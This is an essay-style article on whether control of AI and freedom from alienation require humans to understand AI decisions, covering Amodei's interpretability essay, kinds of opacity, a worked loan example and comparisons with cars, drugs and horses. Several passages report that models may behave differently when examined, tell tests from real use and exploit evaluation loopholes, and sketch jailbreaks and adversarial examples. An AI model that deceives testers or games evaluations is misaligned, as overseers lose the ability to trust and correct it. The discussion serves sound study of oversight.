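# Human understanding of AI decisions as a condition for control and against alienation

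## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software, read medical scans and help banks and public offices make decisions about people. Most of them are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Many people think humans should be able to understand how these systems reach their outputs, just as someone can explain how a car works, even if not every driver can.

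People who demand that humans understand AI decisions usually give one of two reasons. The first is control. They argue that someone who does not understand a system cannot really steer it, even if they can switch it off. The second is alienation, a disturbed relation to one's work, tools or institutions in which these become foreign. On this view, people whose lives depend on processes they cannot follow become strangers in a world that humans made.

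### The argument in steps

Both reasons start from the same two premises.

1. AI systems make or shape decisions that matter to people.
2. Nobody can explain how these systems reach their outputs.

The control branch adds a claim about what control takes.

3. People control a system only if they can explain how it reaches its outputs.
4. So people do not control these AI systems, even where a human formally has the last word (from 2 and 3).

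The alienation branch adds a claim about what makes a life go badly.

5. It is bad in itself for people to live under processes that nobody can follow.
6. So these AI systems make people's lives worse in one respect, even when every output is correct (from 1, 2 and 5).

Either branch of the argument could fail without the other failing. If long testing showed that some system always does what its operators ask and stops on command, premise 3 would look false, but people would still live under a process that nobody can follow. If most people did not mind living under such a process, like the passenger in Max Weber's example who rides a streetcar with no idea what makes it move, premise 5 would be much weaker. But the engineer at a power company who cannot tell why an AI system has just cut off a district would be no better off.

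The branches also require different people to understand AI decisions. A few hundred specialists might be enough for control, but it is much less clear that their understanding would end anyone else's alienation.

The control branch works only if "explain" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is easiest to defend if explaining an output means naming the internal steps that produced it, whereas premise 3 is easiest to defend if it means knowing what the system will do next. An argument that combines these two senses does not show that anyone lacks control. Much of the philosophical dispute over "meaningful human control", the kind of control that lets a human fairly bear responsibility for what a system does, is about which sense premise 3 needs.

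### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a leading statement of the argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is research that explains the outputs of a model, or trained network, by examining its internal workings. Amodei wants much more of this research before AI becomes far more powerful.

Nearly all of the essay supports the control branch. It begins with premise 2, and Amodei writes that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it. But when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word and not another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake after being right many times. Amodei attributes this to such systems being "grown more than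 they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their developers are like a gardener, who picks the species, water, light and trellis but does not design the plant.

Amodei supports premise 3 by arguing that people who do not know a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that its makers never intended, and so struggle to rule it out. The essay applies this argument to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and at present people can discover them only by trial. The essay also applies the argument to firms that keep AI out of safety-critical work because they cannot set limits on its errors.

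A footnote in the essay weakens the link between understanding and control. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the many systems that people understand, "and sometimes control", in principle but not in detail. If that is right, control does not in general require detailed knowledge, and the argument needs a reason why AI is different. The best reason in the essay is deception. Unlike a snowflake, a model could behave differently when examined, so one that had developed a tendency to deceive might pass every external test. Amodei compares testing for deceit by talking to the model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

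In 2025 Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This does not amount to a plan to deceive, but it does make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the argument depends on that step.

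Amodei addresses the alienation branch only in the essay's last sentence, where he writes that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform the economy and people's lives. "Deserve" makes this a claim about entitlement, which could be true even if the systems were perfectly safe, and he gives no argument for it. He also calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. That statement belongs with control because it follows a remark about how much autonomy the systems will have and how central they will be to the economy and national security, though on its own it could support either branch.

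Another passage fits neither branch well. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, and that this keeps opaque models out of the business. The law benefits applicants, who want a reason for the decision but neither control the model nor necessarily feel estranged by it.

Amodei is an interested party, since Anthropic invests in interpretability and hopes to sell it to industries that need explanations. But premise 2 is awkward for a company to admit about its own product, and Anthropic's researchers admit it too. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they publish their results, they write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The essay set 2027 as the company's target for tools that reliably detect most problems in a model. The field has moved since then, partly toward more modest aims,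 as Neel Nanda describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### How training produces opacity

AI used to be easier to follow. Wenke (2026), *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI"), an interview with the computer scientist Rolf Drechsler for the University of Bremen's magazine, illustrates early AI with the rule that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the program rejected a stool. This approach failed because the world has too many exceptions, and neural networks replaced it.

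A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A loan application, a photograph or a sentence first becomes a list of numbers, which passes through layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a "weight", adds up the products, and passes the sum to the next layer, or zero if the sum is negative. Activations are the numbers the neurons compute for a given input. The last layer gives the output, such as the probability that a borrower will default, or a probability for every word that could come next in a text.

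The weights start out random, so the output is useless. To improve them, the training program runs an example with a known answer through the network and measures how far off the output is. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with the next example. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the known answer is the word that came next. This first stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. In a second stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

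No one decides what a particular weight is for. The developers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, the data, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting weights. Training produces everything else by adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In an image network, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces, though no programmer wrote a definition of either.

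The developers have a file that contains every weight, and they can record every activation and repeat the whole calculation. This lets them trace all the arithmetic that produced an output, but it explains almost nothing about why the model produced that output rather than another.

AI models are hard to understand partly because of their size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models have billions or trillions of adjustable values. A person reading one value per second without stopping would need about 32 years to read a billion and about 32,000 years to read a trillion.

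Even someone who spent 32,000 years reading the values could not understand them, because individual values do not correspond to individual ideas. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked inside language models, they found some neurons that stood for one recognisable word or concept, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated ones. The researchers call this superposition. Training tends to produce it because it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, and nothing in training rewards a layout that humans could read. A single weight therefore plays a part in many unrelated calculations, and its role depends on thousands of other weights.

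Developers also cannot infer a model's internal mechanisms from the goal they set. Very different mechanisms can reach the same low error, and the goal captures only part of what developers want, since predicting the next word overlaps with being accurate and helpful but is a different aim.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a more careful claim than premise 2. It states that researchers "often" cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and that their techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. Premise 2 is easiest to defend if it similarly claims only that, for most outputs of the largest models, nobody can currently give a reliable explanation.

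### Kinds of opacity

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Opacity is a broader notion, since a system is opaque to anyone who cannot explain its outputs, whatever the reason. The same program can therefore be opaque to a customer but clear to the engineer who wrote it.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and he quotes two definitions that do the same. For Paul Humphreys (2009), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, which means roughly everything about the process that bears on what one can know through it. This test is so strict that most of the devices in a house would be opaque to the people who live there. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) shifted the definition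 toward justification. They define a process as opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey all of them.

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The workings may be open to all, but most people lack the training to read them. Or the calculations may involve so many variables, and differ so much from human reasoning, that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow them. These causes call for different remedies. A disclosure law addresses secrecy, and education or a hired expert addresses lack of training, but none of these does much about the mismatch between the calculations and human reasoning.

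Müller instead classifies opacity by who does not know how the system reached its output and whether they could find out. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected person does not know but the institution could find out if it wanted to. For example, a bank may say only that the system has decided. Shallow opacity is therefore more a matter of power than of technology. In "standard" or black-box opacity, the experts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, the experts could not know even with the best efforts.

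Deep opacity would be a serious matter for the whole argument. Müller's cases of it are questions about data, such as whether anyone could ever identify the people in an anonymous dataset. No expert can vouch for the answer, because it depends on methods nobody has invented yet and on other datasets that someone may one day combine with this one. This is convincing about privacy, but it does not carry over to the question of why a network refused a loan yesterday, because the weights and the input are fixed and stored on a disk. Müller's distinction between standard and deep opacity is also rather blurred, since he says that standard opacity, too, concerns what experts can know "even after research".

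Premise 2 requires only standard opacity, not the much stronger claim that nobody could ever explain a network's outputs. Amodei, who bets on reliable diagnostic tools within five to ten years, rejects that stronger claim.

### What there is to understand, and for whom

Behavioural understanding of a system is knowledge of what it will do in different circumstances. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal parts and steps that produce an output. Justificatory understanding is knowledge of the reasons that would make a decision right or wrong.

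The third kind is easy to overlook in discussions led by engineers. Müller thinks it is the root of the whole worry, because a person who asks why their credit card application failed wants to know what could justify the refusal as well as what caused it. Drechsler similarly tells Wenke that explaining an AI system does not mean disclosing its individual weights. He says people often act on a gut feeling but can still usually give a logical argument for what they did, without spending hours on all the experiences behind it, and he would like AI systems to do the same. But an argument given after a decision may have had nothing to do with it, and Drechsler himself complains that present systems decide first and explain afterwards.

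Large models are most obviously hard to understand mechanistically, but behavioural understanding of them is patchy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of safety training that fails when a user puts a harmful request into the past tense. It adds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Premise 2 therefore has some support in the behavioural sense as well, which helps the control branch out of its trap, at least for now.

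People in four roles might have any of these kinds of understanding: the developer who builds the system, the supervisor who works with it and can overrule it, the affected person whose case it decides, and the citizen who has a say in the rules it operates under. They need different things. For example, Wenke describes a research group at the universities of Bremen, Hamburg and Oldenburg working on wind farms that generate explanations of their own faults. The group plans detailed analyses for maintenance technicians and short, plain notices for operators.

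### A refused loan

An example with invented numbers shows how someone can have one kind of understanding without another. A bank scores loan applicants and lends to those with 20 points or more. An applicant gets one point for every €1,000 of yearly income, loses one for every €1,000 of existing debt, and loses ten for every payment missed in the past two years. Ana earns €38,000, owes €12,000 and has missed one payment.

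38 − 12 − 10 = 16

The bank refuses her. Anyone who knows the rule can see that she was four points short, that without the missed payment she would have had 26, and that paying off €4,000 of debt would bring her to exactly 20.

The sum does not show that the refusal was right. The developer can point to repayment records to explain why a missed payment counts for ten points and not five, but arithmetic cannot settle whether it should count against Ana if she missed it while in hospital. A fourth term that took points away for living in a poor district would be just as easy to follow, and many people would call it unjust. The simple rule does give them something definite to object to.

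Now the bank switches to a neural network. It takes 300 inputs, including the three old ones and many details of how Ana uses her account, and passes them through two layers of 200 neurons to a single output, the estimated probability of default. That makes 300 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 100,200 weights, far fewer than a language model has. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.10, so it refuses Ana, whose estimate is 0.13.

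The developer tries some changes. The network gives 0.11 with the missed payment deleted, and 0.12 with the debt cut to €8,000 and the missed payment left in. With both changes it gives 0.12 again, which is worse than deleting the missed payment alone. The developer can check each figure to the last decimal and see that neuron 57 in the first layer had an activation of 1.8, but cannot say what that neuron responds to or why one improvement partly undoes the other. The figures are consistent with two explanations. The training data may have held few people with low debt and a clean record, or that combination may resemble the profile of someone who has only just started to borrow.

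The bank also knows that, among past borrowers whom the network scores at about 0.13, roughly 13 in 100 failed to repay. This is a reasonable basis for a lending policy, but it does not give Ana a reason that is about her.

| Person | Points score | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Behavioural and mechanistic understanding in full; justificatory understanding as far as the repayment records and a view of fairness reach | Behavioural understanding of groups and of the changes tried so far; every weight, but little mechanistic understanding; a justification for the policy, none specific to Ana |
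| Supervisor (a loan officer who can overrule) | The same sum as the developer; can see that the ten points came from a week in hospital, and set them aside | A figure of 0.13 and perhaps a track record; cannot tell whether the network has already allowed for the hospital stay through some other input |
| Affected person (Ana) | All three kinds if the bank publishes the rule and the grounds for it; none if it does not | At most a list of changes that would have altered the result |
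| Citizen | Can read a published rule and argue about whether missed payments should count | Can compare refusal rates between districts; cannot find the criterion to argue about |

If the bank keeps its points rule secret, Ana's two refusal letters could be identical. A law that made the bank open its files would help her in the first case, because she would find a sum she could check and dispute. In the second case she would find 100,200 numbers, and the bank's own developer could not tell her which to contest.

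## Whether AI differs from a car that few drivers understand

Most drivers cannot explain how their cars work, yet hardly anyone thinks this gives them less control. This is an objection to people who want AI to be as explainable as a car. For their comparison to work, AI must differ from a car in something other than what its users know.

### The streetcar passenger

The sociologist Max Weber gave the usual answer in *The Disenchantment of Modern Life*, a passage from his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation". A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets moving, but he does not need to know because he can count on how it will behave. Weber thought that people in pre-industrial societies knew far more about their tools than his listeners knew about theirs, but that his listeners had the "knowledge or belief" that they could find out whenever they wished. He called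 this condition disenchantment. People no longer believe in mysterious forces, so they do not turn to magic, and they expect to master things by calculation.

The car comparison therefore depends on in-principle intelligibility, meaning that someone could explain how the thing works even if most users never learn. A driver who wonders why the engine shakes can ask a mechanic, and if the mechanic can't explain it, an engineer at the manufacturer knows what each part is for. When a user asks why a neural network produced a particular output, even its developer does not know.

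Weber's account does not entirely fit this use of it. The streetcar passenger's belief that someone can explain the motor could be false, and he would ride just as calmly if nobody at the company could. Weber also used the example of money. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer to how money can buy things, so people already depended on at least one institution that experts could not agree how to explain. He also treated learning how something works and mastering it by calculation as much the same achievement, but the developers of a neural network have the whole calculation without being able to explain how the network works.

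### What people know about zippers and bicycles

Psychologists have measured the gap between how little people know about ordinary devices and how much they think they know. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep explanations. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them. Next they answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

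The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, as later researchers calculated from two of the original studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence does not explain it. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

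Some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. People may also answer an easier question at first. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves.

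Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, avoided this difficulty in 2006 by testing people's knowledge directly. She gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the frame, pedals and chain. She then asked them to pick the correct version of each part from four pictures, to check whether a mistake came only from bad drawing. She counted only mistakes that would have badly impaired the bicycle. The most common mistake was in the chain. Those who got it wrong usually drew it around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

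| Group | People | At least one serious mistake in the drawing | At least one wrong picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts, no hint | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Lawson attributed the second group's worse result largely to its higher share of women, who made more mistakes than men in all three groups. Unfamiliarity with bicycles does not explain much, since 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. The first group rated its own understanding at 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it.

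A bicycle is about as easy to understand as a machine can be, since its working parts are in plain view. People can look at the design, so they do not memorize it. Yet Lawson found that having a real bicycle in the room reduced people's mistakes about the design but did not eliminate them.

Another experiment comes close to testing Weber's point. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, reports that in 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that they themselves had access to the explanation. They seem to have counted other people's knowledge as partly their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may do the same with whatever a search engine or an AI system could tell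 them.

Specialists depend on others too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on understanding they do not have themselves. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) adds that scientists may overestimate their understanding just as laypeople do. An engineer's feeling of understanding a machine is therefore weak evidence of actually understanding it. Correctly predicting what will happen when someone changes a part is much better evidence.

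A careful argument about AI doesn't depend on drivers understanding engines, so none of this weakens it. But the argument can't rest on the claim that people understood the things around them until AI came along.

### What makes a car explicable

A car can be explained for at least four reasons: engineers designed its parts for known functions, mechanics can trace faults to parts, experts can explain its behaviour on request, and known physics limits what it can do. A large neural network falls short on all four.

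Engineers designed the spark plug to ignite fuel, so its purpose was known from the start. Developers likewise choose a neural network's layers and the way each neuron adds up its inputs, but these choices explain little about why the network produces a given output, just as the workings of a transistor explain little about a spreadsheet. What the network does with an input depends on its weights, which come from training, so no designer gave any particular weight a job. Researchers do sometimes discover afterwards that a neuron responds to one recognisable thing, much as anatomists discovered what the pancreas does.

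Faults are harder to trace in a neural network than in a car. A mechanic who suspects a part can replace it without changing the rest of the car and see whether the fault disappears. In a network, one weight contributes to many unrelated calculations, so there is usually no single part to replace. Developers mostly correct an error by training the network further on new examples, which changes many weights at once and can introduce errors in answers that used to be right.

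Many experts say openly that they cannot explain these systems. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects such statements. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. But Russell was talking about the lack of a general theory of why training works so well on images and speech, which is a separate question from why one network refused one loan. Engines once lacked a general theory too. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, yet a mechanic could say what every valve was for. With neural networks, people lack both the general theory and this knowledge of what each part does. Ordinary software is a closer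 precedent. According to an essay in Eurozine, an editor of *Der Spiegel* remarked in 1987 that complex operations were often impenetrable even to the people who had programmed them. But those programmers could at least search the code for the line that caused the trouble.

Physics limits a car in a way that makes testing informative. A car that brakes with its wheels just short of locking needs a distance of

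d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.7, that is about 14 metres from 50 km/h and 56 metres from 100 km/h. Someone who has measured both distances can be confident that the distance from 75 km/h lies between them.

Tests of a network do not allow this kind of inference. Campolo and Crawford reproduce an example by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. The network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow and his colleagues traced the problem to networks' nearly linear response to small changes.

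Suppose a neuron adds up n weighted inputs. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change pushes the sum in the same direction, so the sum rises by

ε × n × m

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Let the picture consist of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, let every weight have a size of 0.01, and let ε be 0.004, roughly one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. The sum rises by 0.004 × 150,000 × 0.01 = 6, which could easily be enough to turn one label into another. If the changes have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. A tester who adds random noise to thousands of pictures would therefore conclude that the neuron is very stable. The attacker gets an effect nearly 400 times as large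 from changes that are no bigger.

The laws of physics govern the computer that runs the network, but they do not determine how different two pictures must be before the network gives them different labels.

### An engine and a driving system in the same car

The difference is easiest to see in a car that has both a petrol engine and a learned driving system, a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. The engine might misfire one morning, and the car might brake hard on an empty road that afternoon.

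The car's computer has stored a code for a misfire in cylinder 3. The mechanic swaps that cylinder's ignition coil with the one from cylinder 2 and starts the engine. If the misfire moves to cylinder 2, the mechanic can tell the owner that the coil no longer produces a proper spark. A new coil fixes the problem without changing the other cylinders.

The manufacturer has the camera images, all the activations and the braking command that the network produced. Its engineers can replay the scene and edit it. If the car no longer brakes once they remove the shadow of a bridge, they know that this shadow made the difference in this scene, which is more than the driver knew. They still do not know why the car drove through a hundred similar shadows without braking, or which shadow will make it brake next. So they add scenes with shadows to the training data and retrain the network. Then they have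 to check that false braking has become rarer and that the car still brakes for a dark lorry.

How much they can find out depends partly on the design. Some systems use one network to detect objects and a separate program to plan the route. The log of such a system shows whether the car braked because the network reported an obstacle or because the planner reacted wrongly to a clear road. This identifies the faulty component, but that component may be a network that nobody can interpret.

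The engine and the driving system share some limits. The learned system cannot stop the car in a shorter distance than the tyres allow, and engineers can add an ordinary program that caps its speed. These limits constrain how the car moves but do not determine when it brakes. Campolo and Crawford mention the risk that an attacker could make self-driving cars misread stop signs. Such a car might drive through a junction even though its brakes work. People who cite the car as a model of an explicable machine are thinking of its mechanical parts, but a self-driving car also depends on a learned system.

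### Medicine, animals and crops

Cars may be the wrong standard, because people rely on many things that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. London thinks it is reasonable to demand an explanation from a bridge engineer, because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is far less complete, and the results of a well-run trial often deserve more trust than the theory that led to it.

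Plausible theories have done a lot of harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the control group. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

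Elkus (2020) goes further in *All Boxes Are Black*. He quotes the software executive Peter Wang, who said that everyone who swallows a pill is already weighing the chance of a cure against the chance of complications. Elkus infers that all boxes are black and that the term "black box" does more harm than good. But if the term covers both spark plugs and lithium, it no longer distinguishes fields where people know the causes from fields where they do not, and London's argument depends on that distinction.

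One of London's own examples is awkward for him. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict who will die of pneumonia, and found that a neural network ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survive. London replies that the ranking correctly predicts what happens under normal practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He is right, but a hospital that checked the model against past records would find no error, since the records contain the same pattern. A trial with real patients could reveal the danger, but some of them might die. A doctor who could see that the model counted asthma in a patient's favour would object immediately. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct, and *The virtues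 of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretability in medicine.

The main reply to the comparison with drugs is that people accept unexplained drugs under conditions that much of AI does not meet. One condition is a trial that resembles later use. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers therefore need about three million uses without a failure. The result holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. London admits that patients in a clinic often differ from patients in a trial, but both groups have human bodies. Users can send a general-purpose AI system any text they like, and some of them are looking for input that makes it fail. A drug also works the same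 way inside and outside a trial, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Another condition is a limited scope of action. A pill acts in the body of the person who swallowed it, and regulators approve it for listed uses. London would similarly restrict each medical AI system to tasks for which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. If a network that detects eye disease in retinal images meets these requirements, its opacity alone is a poor reason to reject it. A general-purpose assistant cannot meet them because nobody can list all its uses.

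Unexplained things can also interact badly. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers without explanations "intellectual debt", and in a passage that Slashdot quotes, he warns that people expect to find the explanations later but too often never do. Pharmacologists explained how aspirin works in the 1970s. Until they know how a drug works, they can't use its mechanism to predict how it will interact with other drugs. Twenty drugs make 190 possible pairs, and testing each drug separately tests none of those pairs. The same applies to twenty opaque AI systems that act on one another's outputs.

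Animals and crops are even closer to AI than drugs are, because people shaped them by selection without designing their internal workings. Farmers kept horses and improved wheat for thousands of years without any knowledge of neurons or genes. They relied on long experience instead of explanation. Riders know what frightens a horse, and what they learn from one horse mostly holds for the next, since a foal grows up to be much like its parents. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, and a new model can fail at something the old one did well. A bolting horse also endangers only the people near it, while a single flawed network can be driving every car in a fleet. People did lose control through ignorance when they released organisms whose spread they could not limit. Australia, for example, imported cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in its sugar cane and has never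 been able to get rid of them.

These cases count against premise 3, the claim that people control a system only if they can explain how it reaches its outputs. A rider controls a horse most of the time without being able to explain its behavior. The cases matter less to the alienation branch, but anyone who defends that branch must accept that lithium makes its users' lives a little worse simply because nobody can fully explain how it works.

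### Enchanted determinism and its opposite

Campolo and Crawford focus on what happens when people say that nobody can explain deep learning. They note that Weber's word for disenchantment, *Entzauberung*, literally means removing the magic, and they argue that talk about AI puts the magic back. This talk, which they call "enchanted determinism", presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal who people really are. In their view, this protects the people who build such systems, who can point to the accuracy when they sell a system and to the mystery when it does harm.

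Campolo and Crawford give the example of the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game left Lee "speechless", and a reporter wrote of machine genius. Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human players. Their correction is useful, but it applies to every move the program made, including weak ones, so it cannot explain why the program chose this one.

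Campolo and Crawford's argument works better for a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. They took photographs from a dating site, used a neural network to turn each face into 4,096 scores, and trained a simple statistical model to predict sexual orientation from the scores. The model was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while human judges were right for 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski said the results were consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But nobody knew what the scores measured, and they may have reflected the pose, lighting and haircut that people chose for their dating photographs. Campolo and Crawford object that Wang and Kosinski gave an accuracy rate instead of an explanation, and that accuracy doesn't settle whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face at all.

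Premise 2, that nobody can explain how these systems reach their outputs, is the sort of statement they worry about, because it can be true and still serve as an excuse. A company can explain why it built the system, which data and labels it chose, what it counted as success and whom it used the system to judge, even if no one can interpret the weights well enough to explain a particular output.

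The former philosophy professor David Weinberger draws nearly the opposite lesson in Aeon's *Our world is a black box*. When people complain that they do not know how machine learning works, he takes them to be admitting that it does work. Weinberger (2023) argues in *A Plea for Inexplicability* that it sometimes works because it has picked up something true about the world that is too complex for anyone to explain. Much of everyday life is also too complex to explain. Nobody can say why a particular leaf landed on a particular spot, although every step in its fall had a cause. Even the time a coin takes to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa depends slightly on nearby pigeons and distant stars. Weinberger sees explanations as tools that people make for a purpose, and he thinks the world was never fully explicable. He does not oppose interpretability research, which he thinks can be a powerful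 weapon against bias, but he rejects the idea that inexplicability is always a failure.

He has a point about explanation in general, since a complete account of a coin's fall would be useless. But the coin is a poor model for a neural network. A physicist can ignore the pigeons because the laws of physics show how little pigeons can affect the fall, whereas nobody had a comparable reason to ignore the faint pattern on the photograph of the panda.

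It is also doubtful that a network is opaque because the world is. Suppose a bank trained a large network on thousands of decisions made with the simple points rule that refused Ana. The network might learn to reproduce the rule almost perfectly, but its weights would still be very hard to read, even though the rule fits on one line. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can also be equally accurate but quite different inside, and that difference cannot come from the world. Weinberger allows that some things are inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet, and this may be true of much that is puzzling about networks.

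Weinberger's view is most troubling on the question of responsibility, where Campolo and Crawford's is strongest. He compares the outputs of machine learning to accidents, and he writes that calling something an accident usually means giving up on assigning responsibility for it. That is harmless when the accident involves a leaf, but he concedes in a footnote that it is not so easy with car crashes. Although investigators cannot reconstruct every collision in a pile-up, they can usually establish who was driving too fast.

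## Whether control requires understanding

Diplomats and campaigners were debating control over autonomous weapons years before most people had used a chatbot. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. If one kills civilians by mistake, perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed, because the commander did not choose the target and the programmer did not launch the weapon. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Critics also doubted that robots could tell civilians from combatants, and some held that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong however well it performs.

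*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) says that Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks.

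The phrase left open how much a person must understand. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports agreement on some basic requirements: "predictable, reliable and transparent" technology, accurate information for the user, and a chance to intervene in time. But a weapon may be predictable without being transparent, behaving the same way in thousands of trials though nobody can read its software, and a perfectly readable program may still do something unexpected in fog. Liu and Xu set a stricter requirement, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. This is premise 3 in its mechanistic sense, and they treat it as part of what meaningful control is rather than arguing for it.

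### A theory borrowed from the free will debate

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define meaningful human control. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of when people are responsible for their own actions, which requires "guidance control". This has two conditions. First, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons, so that the person would act differently in a broad enough range of cases where there was a strong reason to. An agoraphobic does not meet this condition if he sees someone in trouble on the street and agrees that he ought to help, but cannot leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own, which it becomes when they accept that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them for it. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second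 condition.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew they were relying on chance, even though they could neither predict nor explain the result. So people can be responsible for relying on a process whose individual results they do not understand, as long as they know what kind of process it is.

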